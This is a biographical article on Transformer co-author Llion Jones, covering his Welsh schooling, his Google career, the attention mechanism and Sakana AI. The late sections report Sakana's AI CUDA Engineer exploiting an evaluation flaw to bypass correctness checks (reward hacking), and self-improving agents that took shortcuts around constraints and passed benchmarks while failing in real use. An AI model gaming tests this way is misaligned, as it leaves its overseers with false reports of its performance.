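# Llion Jones: from North Wales and Google Research to Sakana AI

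## Education in Wales and Birmingham, and the way into Google

Llion Jones is a Welsh computer scientist and one of the eight Google researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. His career matters chiefly because of what other people built on that paper. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from data. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Most of these models use the Transformer design, which relies on attention, an operation by which each part of a text draws information from other parts according to their relevance. Earlier designs read a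 text one step at a time. "I was on the team that created the 'T' in ChatGPT," Jones said in Advisor Perspectives' column *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023). He has since questioned, in a public debate, whether ever larger Transformers will lead to general intelligence, according to Sakana AI (2026), which described him as "one of the inventors of the Transformer".

Few records cover the years before Google. The University of Birmingham confirms Jones's degrees, but almost everything else comes from interviews he gave to journalists years later. The earliest appeared in 2018 in two Welsh local newspapers, the North Wales Chronicle and the Cambrian News, when Jones was 34 and a software engineer at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Both articles are about a local student who got a job at Google, and neither mentions the Transformer paper, which was then about a year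 old. This counts in their favour as evidence, because Jones did not yet have a famous result around which to arrange his life story.

Most of the quotations in the two articles match nearly word for word, so both probably go back to a single interview or to a press release, perhaps from Jones's old college. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence. The articles are most useful for the details that only one of them printed, namely the story of the job search in the North Wales Chronicle and the grades in the Cambrian News.

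### Abergynolwyn and Dolgellau

Jones was born in Bangor, a small university city on the north coast of Wales, and grew up there and in Abergynolwyn, a village in the south of the same county, Gwynedd. He put the village's population at 200 and liked to contrast that with the 20,000 people who worked at Mountain View. Later reports, including Nation.Cymru's *AI expert to address National Centre for Learning Welsh conference* from May 2026, name the same two places.

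By his own account, Jones did not try at secondary school because he did not think he could do better. "I was a C-grade student since I didn't try," he told the Cambrian News. His grades improved at Coleg Meirion-Dwyfor, a further-education college, where he studied at the campus in Dolgellau, an inland market town. He took A-levels, the exams on which British universities mostly base their offers, in mathematics, computing, physics and chemistry, and got two As and two Bs.

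Jones learned to program at college, according to the 2018 interviews, which is later than many programmers. Software had been "basically 'magic'" to him before that. He was hooked when he found out how a computer works inside and that, with the right code, he could make it do anything he liked. He had written himself off as a C student, and he said the discovery also helped him understand things he had thought were beyond him. According to a 2024 magazine history of the Transformer paper, for which all eight authors gave interviews, he loved computers as a boy in Wales "because it was not normal". The two accounts are compatible, since he could have been fond of computers for years before he learned to program one.

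Jones gave most of the credit to a teacher, Graham Hall. In the Cambrian News he called Hall the first teacher to see potential in him and help him realise it, and in both papers Hall is his fondest memory of the college. Neither article gives Hall's subject. Jones's improvement may have been less sharp than the articles suggest, since a local paper is likely to favour a story in which the local college made the difference. The only hard measure available is his A-level results, which were good and clearly better than a C average, but short of the straight As one might expect from someone who later helped to redesign the field.

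### Birmingham

After Dolgellau, Jones studied at the University of Birmingham, in the English Midlands. He received a BSc in Artificial Intelligence and Computer Science in 2008 and an MSc in Advanced Computer Science in 2009, according to *Transforming our everyday*, an article in the university's alumni magazine, *Old Joe*. His BSc was first-class, the highest class of British undergraduate degree, according to both 2018 newspaper articles.

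The university's date of 2008 for Jones's degree is the one to use, since the university awarded the degree and should know when. *How Sakana AI Founders Are Pushing The Boundaries Of Adaptive AI?* (Rayan, 2024) instead puts his undergraduate years at 2002 to 2006. The article, on a site that earns commissions from its links, is also careless elsewhere. It introduces all three founders of Sakana AI as former Google employees, then gives Ren Ito a career history that doesn't include Google. Rayan's dates are still plausible, because someone aged 34 in 2018 turned 18, the usual age for starting university in Britain, in 2001 or 2002, whereas a three-year degree ending in 2008 would have begun in 2005. The interviews don't explain the difference, but Jones may have started late or taken longer than usual.

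At Birmingham, Jones took a course in artificial intelligence that presented neural networks as a historical curiosity, something researchers had once tried. This was a common view at the time. In the 2000s most of the field had moved on to other methods, and the results that revived neural networks, above all in image recognition, came in the early 2010s, after Jones had left. He grew curious about them anyway, but how far he pursued this as a student is unclear, since the university's profiles mention no project or dissertation of his on the subject. Old Joe reports only that his fascination with AI developed at Birmingham.

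The university has since publicised its connection with Jones. It gave him an honorary degree at its summer graduations in July 2026, which the University of Birmingham's *Seven honorary degree recipients for 25/26 summer graduations* describes as its highest honour. The alumni magazine calls the Transformer paper "his seminal research paper", although he was one of eight authors. On the University of Birmingham's *Llion Jones* page, part of a publicity campaign, Jones praised the lecturers as supportive and of very high quality, and said that what he learned there had set him up for his later success.

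### Two applications to Google

Jones received his master's degree in July 2009, during the recession that followed the financial crisis. He could not find work and lived on unemployment benefits for months. According to the North Wales Chronicle, which has the fullest account of what came next, he sent a CV to Google's London office for a generic "software engineer" position after six months of unsuccessful applications and interviews. He passed two phone interviews, but by the time Google got back to him, he had just started a job in Birmingham, and he turned Google down.

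Eighteen months later, a different Google recruiter asked whether he would like to apply again. He applied, went through the full interview process, and ended up in California.

It is slightly unclear what Jones turned down. The article says he declined an "offer" after two phone interviews, but that would be few for a company known for putting candidates through many rounds. He may have declined a job, or just as easily an invitation to the next round, which a reporter, or Jones looking back, shortened to "offer". The order of events is the same either way.

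The 2024 magazine history gives a different order of events. In that account, Jones lived on the dole, found a job at a local company, and only then applied to Google, as a "hail Mary", a desperate long shot. It describes a single, successful application and does not mention a recruiter.

| | 2018 newspaper account | 2024 magazine account |
|---|---|---|
| First approach to Google | While unemployed, after six months of failed applications | After starting the local job |
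| Outcome | Passed two phone interviews, then declined | Got the job |
| Second approach | A recruiter made contact 18 months later | None mentioned |

Both versions presumably come from Jones, so neither writer had better access. The 2018 account deserves more weight because it is six years closer to the events and includes details that are hard to produce by accident: the number of phone interviews, the slow reply, the 18 months. The longer story could also easily have been shortened into the other one. A writer fitting eight biographies into one article has good reason to merge two applications, and the merged version is incomplete rather than false, because the successful application did come after the Birmingham job. Only the "hail Mary" doesn't fit, since a long shot sounds more like an unemployed graduate sending a CV to London than an employed programmer answering a recruiter's message.

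A BBC report from November 2025 slightly supports the 2018 version. In *AI pioneer calls for UK to 'be brave' in tech race*, Huw Thomas wrote that Jones had worked in the British tech industry "before being recruited by Google". That wording fits a recruiter contacting Jones first, though journalists also use "recruited" for anyone who gets a job.

None of these accounts names the Birmingham employer. Rayan's article does name a company, with a start date of November 2009, but it gives the wrong years for the degree. The start date is also only four months after the master's degree, too early for six months of failed applications followed by two interviews and a wait.

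Jones has given differing accounts of how much a CV matters in getting into Google. Speaking to readers in rural Gwynedd through the Cambrian News, he said that nobody needs "a glowing CV" because the company cares mostly about programming ability and has a very specific interviewing technique for testing it. He encouraged people who wished they worked there to go for it. On the University of Birmingham page, addressing prospective students, he said he thinks he got in without a referral (a recommendation from someone already on the staff) because his CV had such a good computer science school on it. These statements can both be true if they describe different stages. Without a referral, an applicant needs a CV that interests a recruiter before anyone tests their programming, and the interviews then decide the outcome. Jones had passed two of those interviews at the first attempt, which may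 also be why a second recruiter messaged him a year and a half later.

### The start date

Sources differ by about a year on when Jones joined Google. The Cambrian News says he had been with the company since 2012, and the North Wales Chronicle says he had been at its Mountain View campus since 2012. Jones appeared at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, in 2025 and 2026, and its speaker biography, *Llion Jones*, says he joined Google as a software engineer in 2011.

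The job search roughly supports a 2012 start. Six months from July 2009 gives January 2010, when the CV went to London. Allowing a few weeks or months for the interviews and the slow reply, then another 18 months, puts the second recruiter's message in the second half of 2011. Jones then had a second round of interviews and a move from Birmingham to California. A start in 2012 fits this timeline well, though one in the last weeks of 2011 is just possible. He may also have signed an offer in 2011 and started work in 2012, which would explain why both years appear, but this is a guess. 2012 is the better date because the 2018 newspaper reports are much closer to the event than the mid-2020s conference biography, and Jones was still working at Google when he spoke to the newspapers.

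The date of Jones's departure from Google is more certain. Advisor Perspectives reported in July 2023 that he had confirmed that month he was leaving, after about eleven years counting from 2012. The "10 years" in Nation.Cymru must therefore be rounded, since exactly ten years would mean he started in 2013, and no source gives that date.

A third year, 2015, appears in the University of Birmingham's announcement of the honorary degree. That is the year Jones joined Google Research, the company's research division, after about three years as an ordinary software engineer at Google.

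## YouTube, Google Research and the Transformer paper

Jones worked as a software engineer on YouTube from 2012, according to *Google A.I. researcher says he left to build a startup* (2023), Newsio's copy of a CNBC article. The best evidence that he moved to research in 2015 is his LinkedIn profile, cited in the same article, where he dated his work on "machine intelligence and natural language understanding" from that year. This is only his own word, but nothing contradicts the date, and the earliest research paper listed under his name followed in 2016. Nobody seems to have recorded what he built at YouTube. A short biography on the Chinese-language news site BlockTempo says he was at Delcam, a Birmingham maker of design software, before YouTube, so Delcam may well be the local employer that Jones leaves unnamed in interviews.

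At Google Research his manager was Illia Polosukhin, whose team worked on answering questions that people typed into the search box. Answers had to arrive within milliseconds. The standard tool for language at the time was the recurrent network, which processes text word by word and carries a memory forward as it goes. In a 2024 panel discussion that BlockTempo transcribed, Polosukhin said his team needed models that could get through many documents quickly, and that recurrent networks could not.

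Two of Jones's early papers came out of this work. In *WikiReading*, Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016) built a large test in which a program has to read a Wikipedia article and supply a fact about its subject. Jones was the third of eight authors, who also included Polosukhin and a colleague named Matthew Kelcey. A year later, in *Accurate Supervised and Semi-Supervised Machine Reading for Long Documents*, Hewlett, Jones and colleagues (2017) cut each document into small overlapping windows, ran a recurrent network over all the windows at once and used attention to combine the results. Their model answered 76.8% of the WikiReading questions correctly, a record at the time. So in the year of the Transformer paper, Jones was also working on another way around the slowness of recurrent networks, one that used attention but kept the recurrent network.

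According to the 2024 magazine history of the Transformer paper, Jones first heard from Kelcey about self-attention, which is attention among the words of a single text. When Jones later described the Transformer project to him, Kelcey doubted that it would work.

### Why recurrent networks were slow

At each position t in a text, a recurrent network computes a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from the previous state h_{t−1} and the word at position t. It therefore can't process word 50 until it has processed word 49. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that this rules out parallel work within a single training example. This wastes much of the capacity of a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that is fast because it does thousands of calculations at the same time. Engineers can keep the GPU busy by feeding it many sentences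 at once, but with long sentences it runs out of memory.

Recurrent networks also have trouble relating words that are far apart. In "The keys that my sister left on the kitchen table were gone", the verb "were" depends on "keys", nine words earlier. A recurrent network has to carry the information about "keys" through nine updates of its memory, and each update can degrade it. A Transformer can connect "were" to "keys" in one step, even if they are a hundred words apart.

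Self-attention compares every word with every other word, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of n words, each represented by d numbers, one layer needs on the order of n²·d operations, against n·d² for a recurrent layer. Self-attention therefore needs fewer operations as long as n is smaller than d. This was usually the case in translation, since the basic Transformer used 512 numbers per word and most sentences have a few dozen words. For very long texts, self-attention needs more operations than a recurrent layer, and Vaswani and colleagues already suggested letting each word attend only to its neighbourhood in such cases.

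In a talk on the paper's history, Jones said, "We literally designed the transformer to work as fast as possible" on the hardware of the time, as quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones*. The talk shares its title with *Transformer Anecdotes*, a session that AI Week scheduled for May 2026.

### How attention works

The Transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The values hold the information that the network then mixes according to those scores. The whole operation fits in one line:

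$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

- Q, K and V are tables (matrices) that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one token per row.
- K^T is K with its rows and columns swapped. QK^T then contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A large dot product means a good match.
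- d_k is the number of entries in each query and key, 64 in the basic model.
- Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

Suppose a token attends to two tokens, and the scores after division by √d_k are 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. If the values are 10 and 0, the output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 0 = 8.8. Real values are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same for each entry.

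Dividing by √d_k helps keep softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token. In the example, d_k is 64 and its square root is 8, so the undivided scores would have been 16 and 0. Softmax would then have put more than 99.9999% of the weight on the first token. Small changes in the scores would hardly have changed the output, making it hard to train the network, since training depends on measuring which small changes help. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why undivided scores had worked badly in earlier models with long vectors.

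The basic Transformer ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned matrices. Translations made with a single head scored 0.9 points lower on the team's quality measure than those made with the best setting, but 32 heads also did worse than eight. Because attention does not account for word order, the team added sine and cosine values to each token's vector based on the token's position.

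For translation, the Transformer uses a six-layer encoder to process the source sentence and a six-layer decoder to generate the translation. During training the correct translation is already available, so the model can process all positions at once, with a mask that keeps each position from using later tokens. When a trained Transformer translates a new sentence, it still generates one token at a time. The large gain in speed was in training, and Vaswani and colleagues listed "making generation less sequential" as a research goal.

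### The translation tests

The team tested the design on two standard sets of translations, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They scored the output with BLEU, which gives higher scores to machine translations that overlap more with human translations. On one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the basic model trained for 12 hours and a larger version for three and a half days.

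| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Estimated operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.2 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.2 × 10²¹ (French) |
| Transformer, basic | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

An ensemble combines several separately trained models, which usually improves the score but multiplies the computation required. In German, even the basic Transformer beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a sixth of the computation used by the best earlier single model. The larger Transformer needed about a fifth as much computation as the best earlier single model in French, but slightly more than the best one in German.

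Vaswani and colleagues gave the French score as 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but as 41.0 in the running text, most likely a leftover from an earlier draft. In the abstract for the conference, they reported 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German. These lower figures probably date from the submission deadline in May 2017. Niki Parmar, one of the eight, recalled that the French result came in about five minutes before the team submitted the paper, and that the scores kept improving. The difference between the French scores matters because 41.8 beats the best earlier ensemble and 41.0 does not. The German result is a record whichever figure is used.

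A year later, Jones and five of his Transformer co-authors helped investigate how much of the model's lead came from attention itself. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied training and modelling techniques that had arrived with the newer designs to a recurrent network. The improved network outscored the Transformer on both language pairs, and hybrids of the two designs did better still. Part of the Transformer's advantage in translation quality in 2017 therefore came from the techniques used with it. However, no recurrent network could match its ability to process a whole training sentence at once.

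An early test also suggested that the design was good for more than translation. With very little tuning, the team trained a Transformer on only 40,000 English sentences to work out their grammatical structure. It scored 91.3 out of 100, just behind the best comparable system's 91.7.

### What Jones contributed

In a footnote on the first page, the eight authors state that they contributed equally and are listed in random order, so Jones's fifth place doesn't reflect how much he contributed. They also describe each person's work. Jones experimented with new variants of the model and worked on the team's initial codebase, visualizations and efficient inference, which means running the trained model, in this case to produce translations. The visualizations are presumably the pictures in the appendix that show which words a head connects. In one of them, several heads link the verb "making"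 to the words "more difficult" later in the same sentence.

The footnote credits other people with the central ideas. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled attention formula, the multiple heads and the way of marking positions. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built tensor2tensor, a software library that replaced Jones's codebase and, by the team's own account, greatly improved the results. Jones stayed involved after the switch. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) lists him among its 13 authors.

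The paper's "equal contribution" note is the best evidence of Jones's part in the work, because all eight authors put their names to it in 2017, before fame gave anyone a reason to argue about credit. The wording was partly a courtesy, and they settled on it in the rush to finish, but none of them appears to have disputed Jones's part since. He can fairly be called one of the Transformer's inventors, though the idea of building a network on attention did not start with him.

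In TED Talks Daily's *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (2026), Jones described the project as "very organic, bottom-up", with ideas that came from lunches and whiteboards and no pressure from management. He was arguing for more research freedom, so he had a reason to stress this. His co-authors mostly remember it the same way, and several told the magazine that their bosses rarely asked for updates. But the deadline did create plenty of pressure. Gomez, then an intern, said that people weren't sleeping in the last two weeks before it.

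### The title and the name

A couple of nights before the deadline, Uszkoreit noticed that the paper still had no title. Jones, thinking of the Beatles song "All You Need Is Love", suggested "Attention Is All You Need". He told the magazine that it had taken him five seconds and that he hadn't expected the others to use it.

The joke reflected results from the team's ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a model to learn which ones matter. "To our surprise it started getting better," Jones said at the 2024 panel, according to NVIDIA, the chip company that hosted it. In the fuller BlockTempo transcript, the discarded parts include all the convolutions, operations that combine each word with its near neighbours. Vaswani said the team had started with a bare design, added convolutions and later removed them. Jones claimed credit for the title there in front of six of his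 seven co-authors, and the transcript records no objection. The title exaggerates a little, since every layer of the Transformer also contains a small ordinary neural network that processes each token separately.

VentureBeat reported in October 2025 that Jones coined the name "Transformer", but gave no source. The magazine history traces the name to a design document, "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks", that Uszkoreit, Polosukhin and Vaswani wrote before Jones joined them. They decorated it with a cartoon of the toy robots, which Uszkoreit had played with as a child. Uszkoreit said that the name was there from "day zero".

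The design document is much stronger evidence. When Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, asked the panel who had come up with the name, Uszkoreit answered first, and Jones talked about what it meant but did not claim to have thought of it. In the Chinese transcript, Shazeer seems to say he had considered other names, "such as Yaakov", which looks like a garbled credit to Jakob Uszkoreit. Jones also did not claim the name in the TED talk that VentureBeat was covering.

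VentureBeat's report is also unreliable in quoting Jones as saying of the Transformer team that "we didn't actually have a good idea". In the TED transcript, he says that they had the freedom to work on it once they felt they had a good idea. The reporter probably confused the name of the design with the title of the paper.

### Later work at Google and the move to Japan

Polosukhin left Google in early 2017, before the paper was finished. By 2018 Jones was working for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist known for predictions about machine intelligence. Jones told the Cambrian News that the two had regular one-on-one meetings. He was still working on question answering. He said the larger aim was to work out the structure of the human mind, which he called "the most complex thing in the known universe".

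The published work from this period is more practical. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses real, anonymised questions that people had put to Google's search engine. For each question, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one, such as a name, or recorded that the page had no answer. The team released 307,373 examples for training and 7,830 for development, and kept back 7,842 for testing. To see how much human judgments varied, they also had 25 annotators work on each of 302 examples. Jones was the twelfth of 18 authors. Polosukhin was also an author, which suggests that the project began before he left.

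Jones's favourite problem was character-level language modelling, in which a network predicts a text one letter at a time. Researchers score it in bits per character, roughly the amount of information the model still lacks about each next letter, so a lower score is better. In the podcast interview *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025), Jones recalled that papers on recurrent networks used to improve the score from 1.25 to 1.24, and that this was enough to publish. His new team tried a very deep Transformer and got about 1.1. Colleagues came to their desks and politely suggested that they had confused bits with nats, a larger unit. The suspicion was sensible, because 1.1 nats is about 1.6 bits, which would have been a poor score, but the team's figure was correct.

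The paper was *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2019). ML Anthology's *Jones, Llion* lists Rami Al-Rfou as the first of its five authors and Jones as the last. Jones said in the interview that this was the first use of very deep, "decoder-only" Transformers, which keep only the half of the design that writes text, for language modelling. At most, the depth was new, because other Google researchers had already used a decoder-only Transformer to write imitation Wikipedia articles, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, also decoder-only, in 2018.

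Jones later moved to Japan. He was still in Mountain View when he spoke to the Welsh papers in 2018. Bloomberg Law's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google* (2023) reported that he was at Google Japan when he announced his departure in July 2023. No published account gives a more precise date for the move.

*Helpful Neighbors* (Jones, Sproat and colleagues, 2023) is the last of his listed Google papers and the only one with Jones as first author. It is about place names whose spelling does not determine their pronunciation. Houston in New York, for instance, sounds different from Houston in Texas, and someone who knows how New Yorkers say it can guess how to pronounce a dog park named after it. The researchers built a network that makes this kind of guess from the names of nearby places. They applied it to Japanese place names, and it found errors in Google Maps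 and proposed corrections.

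## Leaving Google in 2023 and founding Sakana AI

In July 2023 Jones told Bloomberg that he would leave Google Japan later that month and start a company after some time off. He wrote in a message that Bloomberg Law published on 11 July that the decision had not been easy, but that after "a fantastic decade" it was "time to try something different". Sakana AI dates its founding to that same month. Jones and David Ha, who had led Google's AI research team in Tokyo, presented the company to the press on 17 August.

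By the time of the CNBC interview that Newsio copied, Jones was blunter. He said he bore Google no ill will but blamed "big company-itis". He said the bureaucracy had grown until "I just felt like I couldn't get anything done". He spent every day trying to get access to resources and data, and was distracted from research by questions about why software was malfunctioning and whose fault it was. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google rushed to put large language models into its products. Jones also thought focusing "the entire company around this one technology" made it harder to invent anything else.

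Jones had an interest in making these complaints, since he was launching a rival lab that day, but former colleagues had already complained about the bureaucracy. Several ex-Google scientists and engineers told the columnist in Advisor Perspectives that multiple layers of management had to approve ideas, even at the time of the Transformer. That seems to conflict with Jones's memory of the Transformer project as free of pressure from above. Google probably left researchers alone while they wrote papers and became slow once they wanted to build products. Polosukhin told the same columnist that the company wouldn't move for anything less than "a billion-dollar business".

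Jones also criticized OpenAI. He told CNBC that the company wasn't very innovative because it had built ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E by applying research he did at Google on a large scale. This is fair as far as the Transformer goes. But Google had the same research for more than five years and released its own public chatbot, Bard, only after ChatGPT forced it to.

### Where the eight authors went

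Jones was the last of the eight Transformer authors to leave Google. According to ION Analytics, by early 2024 seven of them had founded companies and the eighth, Łukasz Kaiser, worked at OpenAI. Aidan Gomez had co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, Jakob Uszkoreit the biotechnology company Inceptive, and Polosukhin a blockchain company. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had started Essential AI, and Noam Shazeer ran the chatbot company Character.AI. Sakana AI was the only one of the six companies they founded that was outside North America.

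Two of them moved again in June 2026. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and gave no public reason, Fortune (2026) reported. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani.

### Three founders and a school of fish

Ha became chief executive of Sakana AI and Jones became chief technology officer. The third founder, Ren Ito, was first chief operating officer and is now chairman. Ha had traded derivatives at Goldman Sachs before he went into research. He left Google in 2022 to head research at Stability AI, a company known for image generators. Ito had trained as a lawyer, worked for Japan's foreign ministry, and then held executive posts at Mercari, an online marketplace, and at Stability AI. The press reports from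 August 2023 name only Ha and Jones as founders, so Ito either joined a little later or stayed in the background.

Ha and Jones brought research experience, and Ito presumably brought contacts in Japanese government and business, where the company later found most of its customers. The two researchers' reputations also helped with hiring. When Sakana AI announced its first funding round, Tony Wang of the venture firm 500 Global called their ability to attract talent "staggering". Wang was praising his own investment, but the founding team partly supports his claim, since five of its nine members had worked at Google or at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London.

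Both men had already lived in Tokyo for several years, according to Silicon UK's *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found 'Sakana AI'*. That would mean Jones moved from California around 2020. They said they chose the city for its researchers and technical infrastructure, and for the chance to train models that work well in non-Western societies. Ha later said in an AFP report on SpaceDaily that Japan's "soft power" helped the company attract engineers.

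*Sakana* is Japanese for fish. The name and logo refer to a school of fish, which moves as one because each fish follows simple rules. In the logo, one red fish swims away from the rest, which represents the founders' wish not to do what everyone else does.

At the launch, the two founders described the plan a little differently. Ha spoke of "a large number of smaller models", each with its own strengths and less training data, that would work together on a problem. He cautioned that this was just an idea, Tong reported for Reuters in August 2023. Jones talked about new architectures that might replace or improve on the Transformer. Both disliked the approach of making one Transformer ever larger, and both were interested in evolutionary computation. ITPro's *Ex-Google AI experts launch new startup with tech inspired by nature* describes this as a method in which many programs with random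 differences compete at the same task over many generations.

The company's first well-known result, in 2024, applied evolution to existing models. Its software combined freely available language models in many ways, tested the resulting models and kept the best for the next round, which is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch. A later method lets several models work on one problem together. Sakana Fugu, a product launched in 2026, is a coordinating model that distributes a task among a pool of other models. Ha's idea survived in an altered form, since many of the cooperating models are large ones that other companies trained at great expense. Sakana AI's savings therefore depend partly on its competitors' spending. Jones's interest in new architectures led to the Continuous Thought Machine.

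### Funding and growth

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Seed round | $30 million | Not announced |
| September 2024 | Series A | About $200 million | Over $1 billion |
| November 2025 | Series B, first announcement | $135 million | About $2.65 billion |
| January 2026 | Investment by Google | Undisclosed | Not announced |
| April 2026 | Series B, enlarged total | $200 million | About $2.7 billion |

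Lux Capital led the seed round, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, also invested. Nvidia and Japan's three largest banking groups joined the second round, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A*. That round made the company the fastest Japanese start-up to reach a value of $1 billion, as the Japan Science and Technology Agency noted in its *Interview with Ren Ito, co-founder of fast-rising Sakana AI* (2025).

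Press reports of Sakana AI's November 2025 valuation range from $2.5 billion to $2.65 billion. Most of the difference depends on whether the figure includes the $135 million of new investment. Firstpost's $2.5 billion excludes it, while the $2.635 billion in eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* includes it.

Google invested in Sakana AI two and a half years after Jones left Google. Its Gemini models trailed ChatGPT among Japanese companies, and Google wanted help promoting them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Boost Gemini's Presence in Japan* (2026). In return, Sakana AI could build products on Google's models for intended customers including banks and government.

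In April 2026 Sakana AI said it had raised $412 million in total, and it has announced no further round since. Its three announced rounds add up to about $430 million. The difference probably comes from exchange rates, since the company converted its yen total at 160 to the dollar. Sakana AI also called its business with large companies "healthy and growing" but published no revenue, so the valuation mainly reflects what investors expect.

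Sakana AI had ten people in April 2024, when it had just won a government grant of supercomputer time (The Japan Times, 2024). By September 2025 it had more than 100, including contractors, according to AFP.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI had to withdraw one of its most striking claims, about a system it had just announced called the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that tell an Nvidia GPU how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. It translated code from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into kernels, then generated variants, timed them and used the best to produce the next generation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* recorded the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch.

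Outside programmers tested the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code and said the team should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

In a statement preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Kernels were supposed to be both correct and fast. A program that skips the work is very fast, so once wrong answers could pass, selection for speed favoured kernels that skipped it. Researchers call this reward hacking, when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to test. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared it to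 marking one's own homework.

Sakana AI apologised the same week, thanked the user who had found the exploit, tightened its evaluation and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real gains looked closer to 10% to 100%, which is at most a doubling of speed.

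In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It introduced robust-kbench, a stricter test that checks kernels under more varied conditions, and added language models to filter out incorrect kernels. On this test the new system still beat PyTorch in practical applications. TechCrunch's verdict that the system "didn't work" was therefore right about the advertised speeds but too harsh on the approach. The company responded quickly and openly, but it should have caught the error itself, because PyTorch already relies on heavily optimised kernels for common operations and a hundredfold improvement over it suggests a bug.

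Jones is not listed as an author on *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) or the revised paper. Ha is the only founder listed on either. As chief technology officer, Jones may have had some say in what the company released, but no published account describes him as involved in the episode.

### Self-improvement and a change of plan in 2026

In June 2026 the company set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build their own successors. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four phases for the work. The lab first builds models designed to act as agents, then has them do research on their own. In the third phase, agents write and test the code of the models they run on. In the last, the lab spreads the method to countries and institutions that can't afford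 the largest computing clusters.

Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, raising it by 30 percentage points. In March 2026, *Nature* published an article about the company's The AI Scientist, which automates research from the idea to the finished paper. A Sakana AI agent also won a programming contest against 804 human participants, using about $1,300 worth of computing.

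These results show that automated search can achieve a lot with modest computing power. They don't yet demonstrate the third phase, because the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the program around a language model, not the model itself. The company also listed its own failures, including agents that found shortcuts around their constraints and changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use. It called these the central engineering problem of self-improvement. The AI CUDA Engineer had already shown why, because a system that improves itself against a faulty test gets better at exploiting the fault.

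Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, joined Sakana AI in September 2026. He co-wrote the 1997 paper on LSTM, for years the most successful kind of recurrent network, and a 2018 paper with Ha. Some accounts call him chief scientific officer, but the company calls him Chief Scientific Advisor, which suggests a less executive role.

Schmidhuber's arrival gave Sakana AI two people with a claim to the Transformer. At a company symposium in Tokyo on 26 October, he said that he had published a first variant in 1991, of the kind now called a linear Transformer. Sakana AI (2026) repeated the claim in its report on the event, but on its company page it credits the 2017 paper with introducing the Transformer. The two designs are related, but the 1991 network had no softmax, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of the 2017 design grows with the square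 of the length. Today's large language models mostly descend from the 2017 design.

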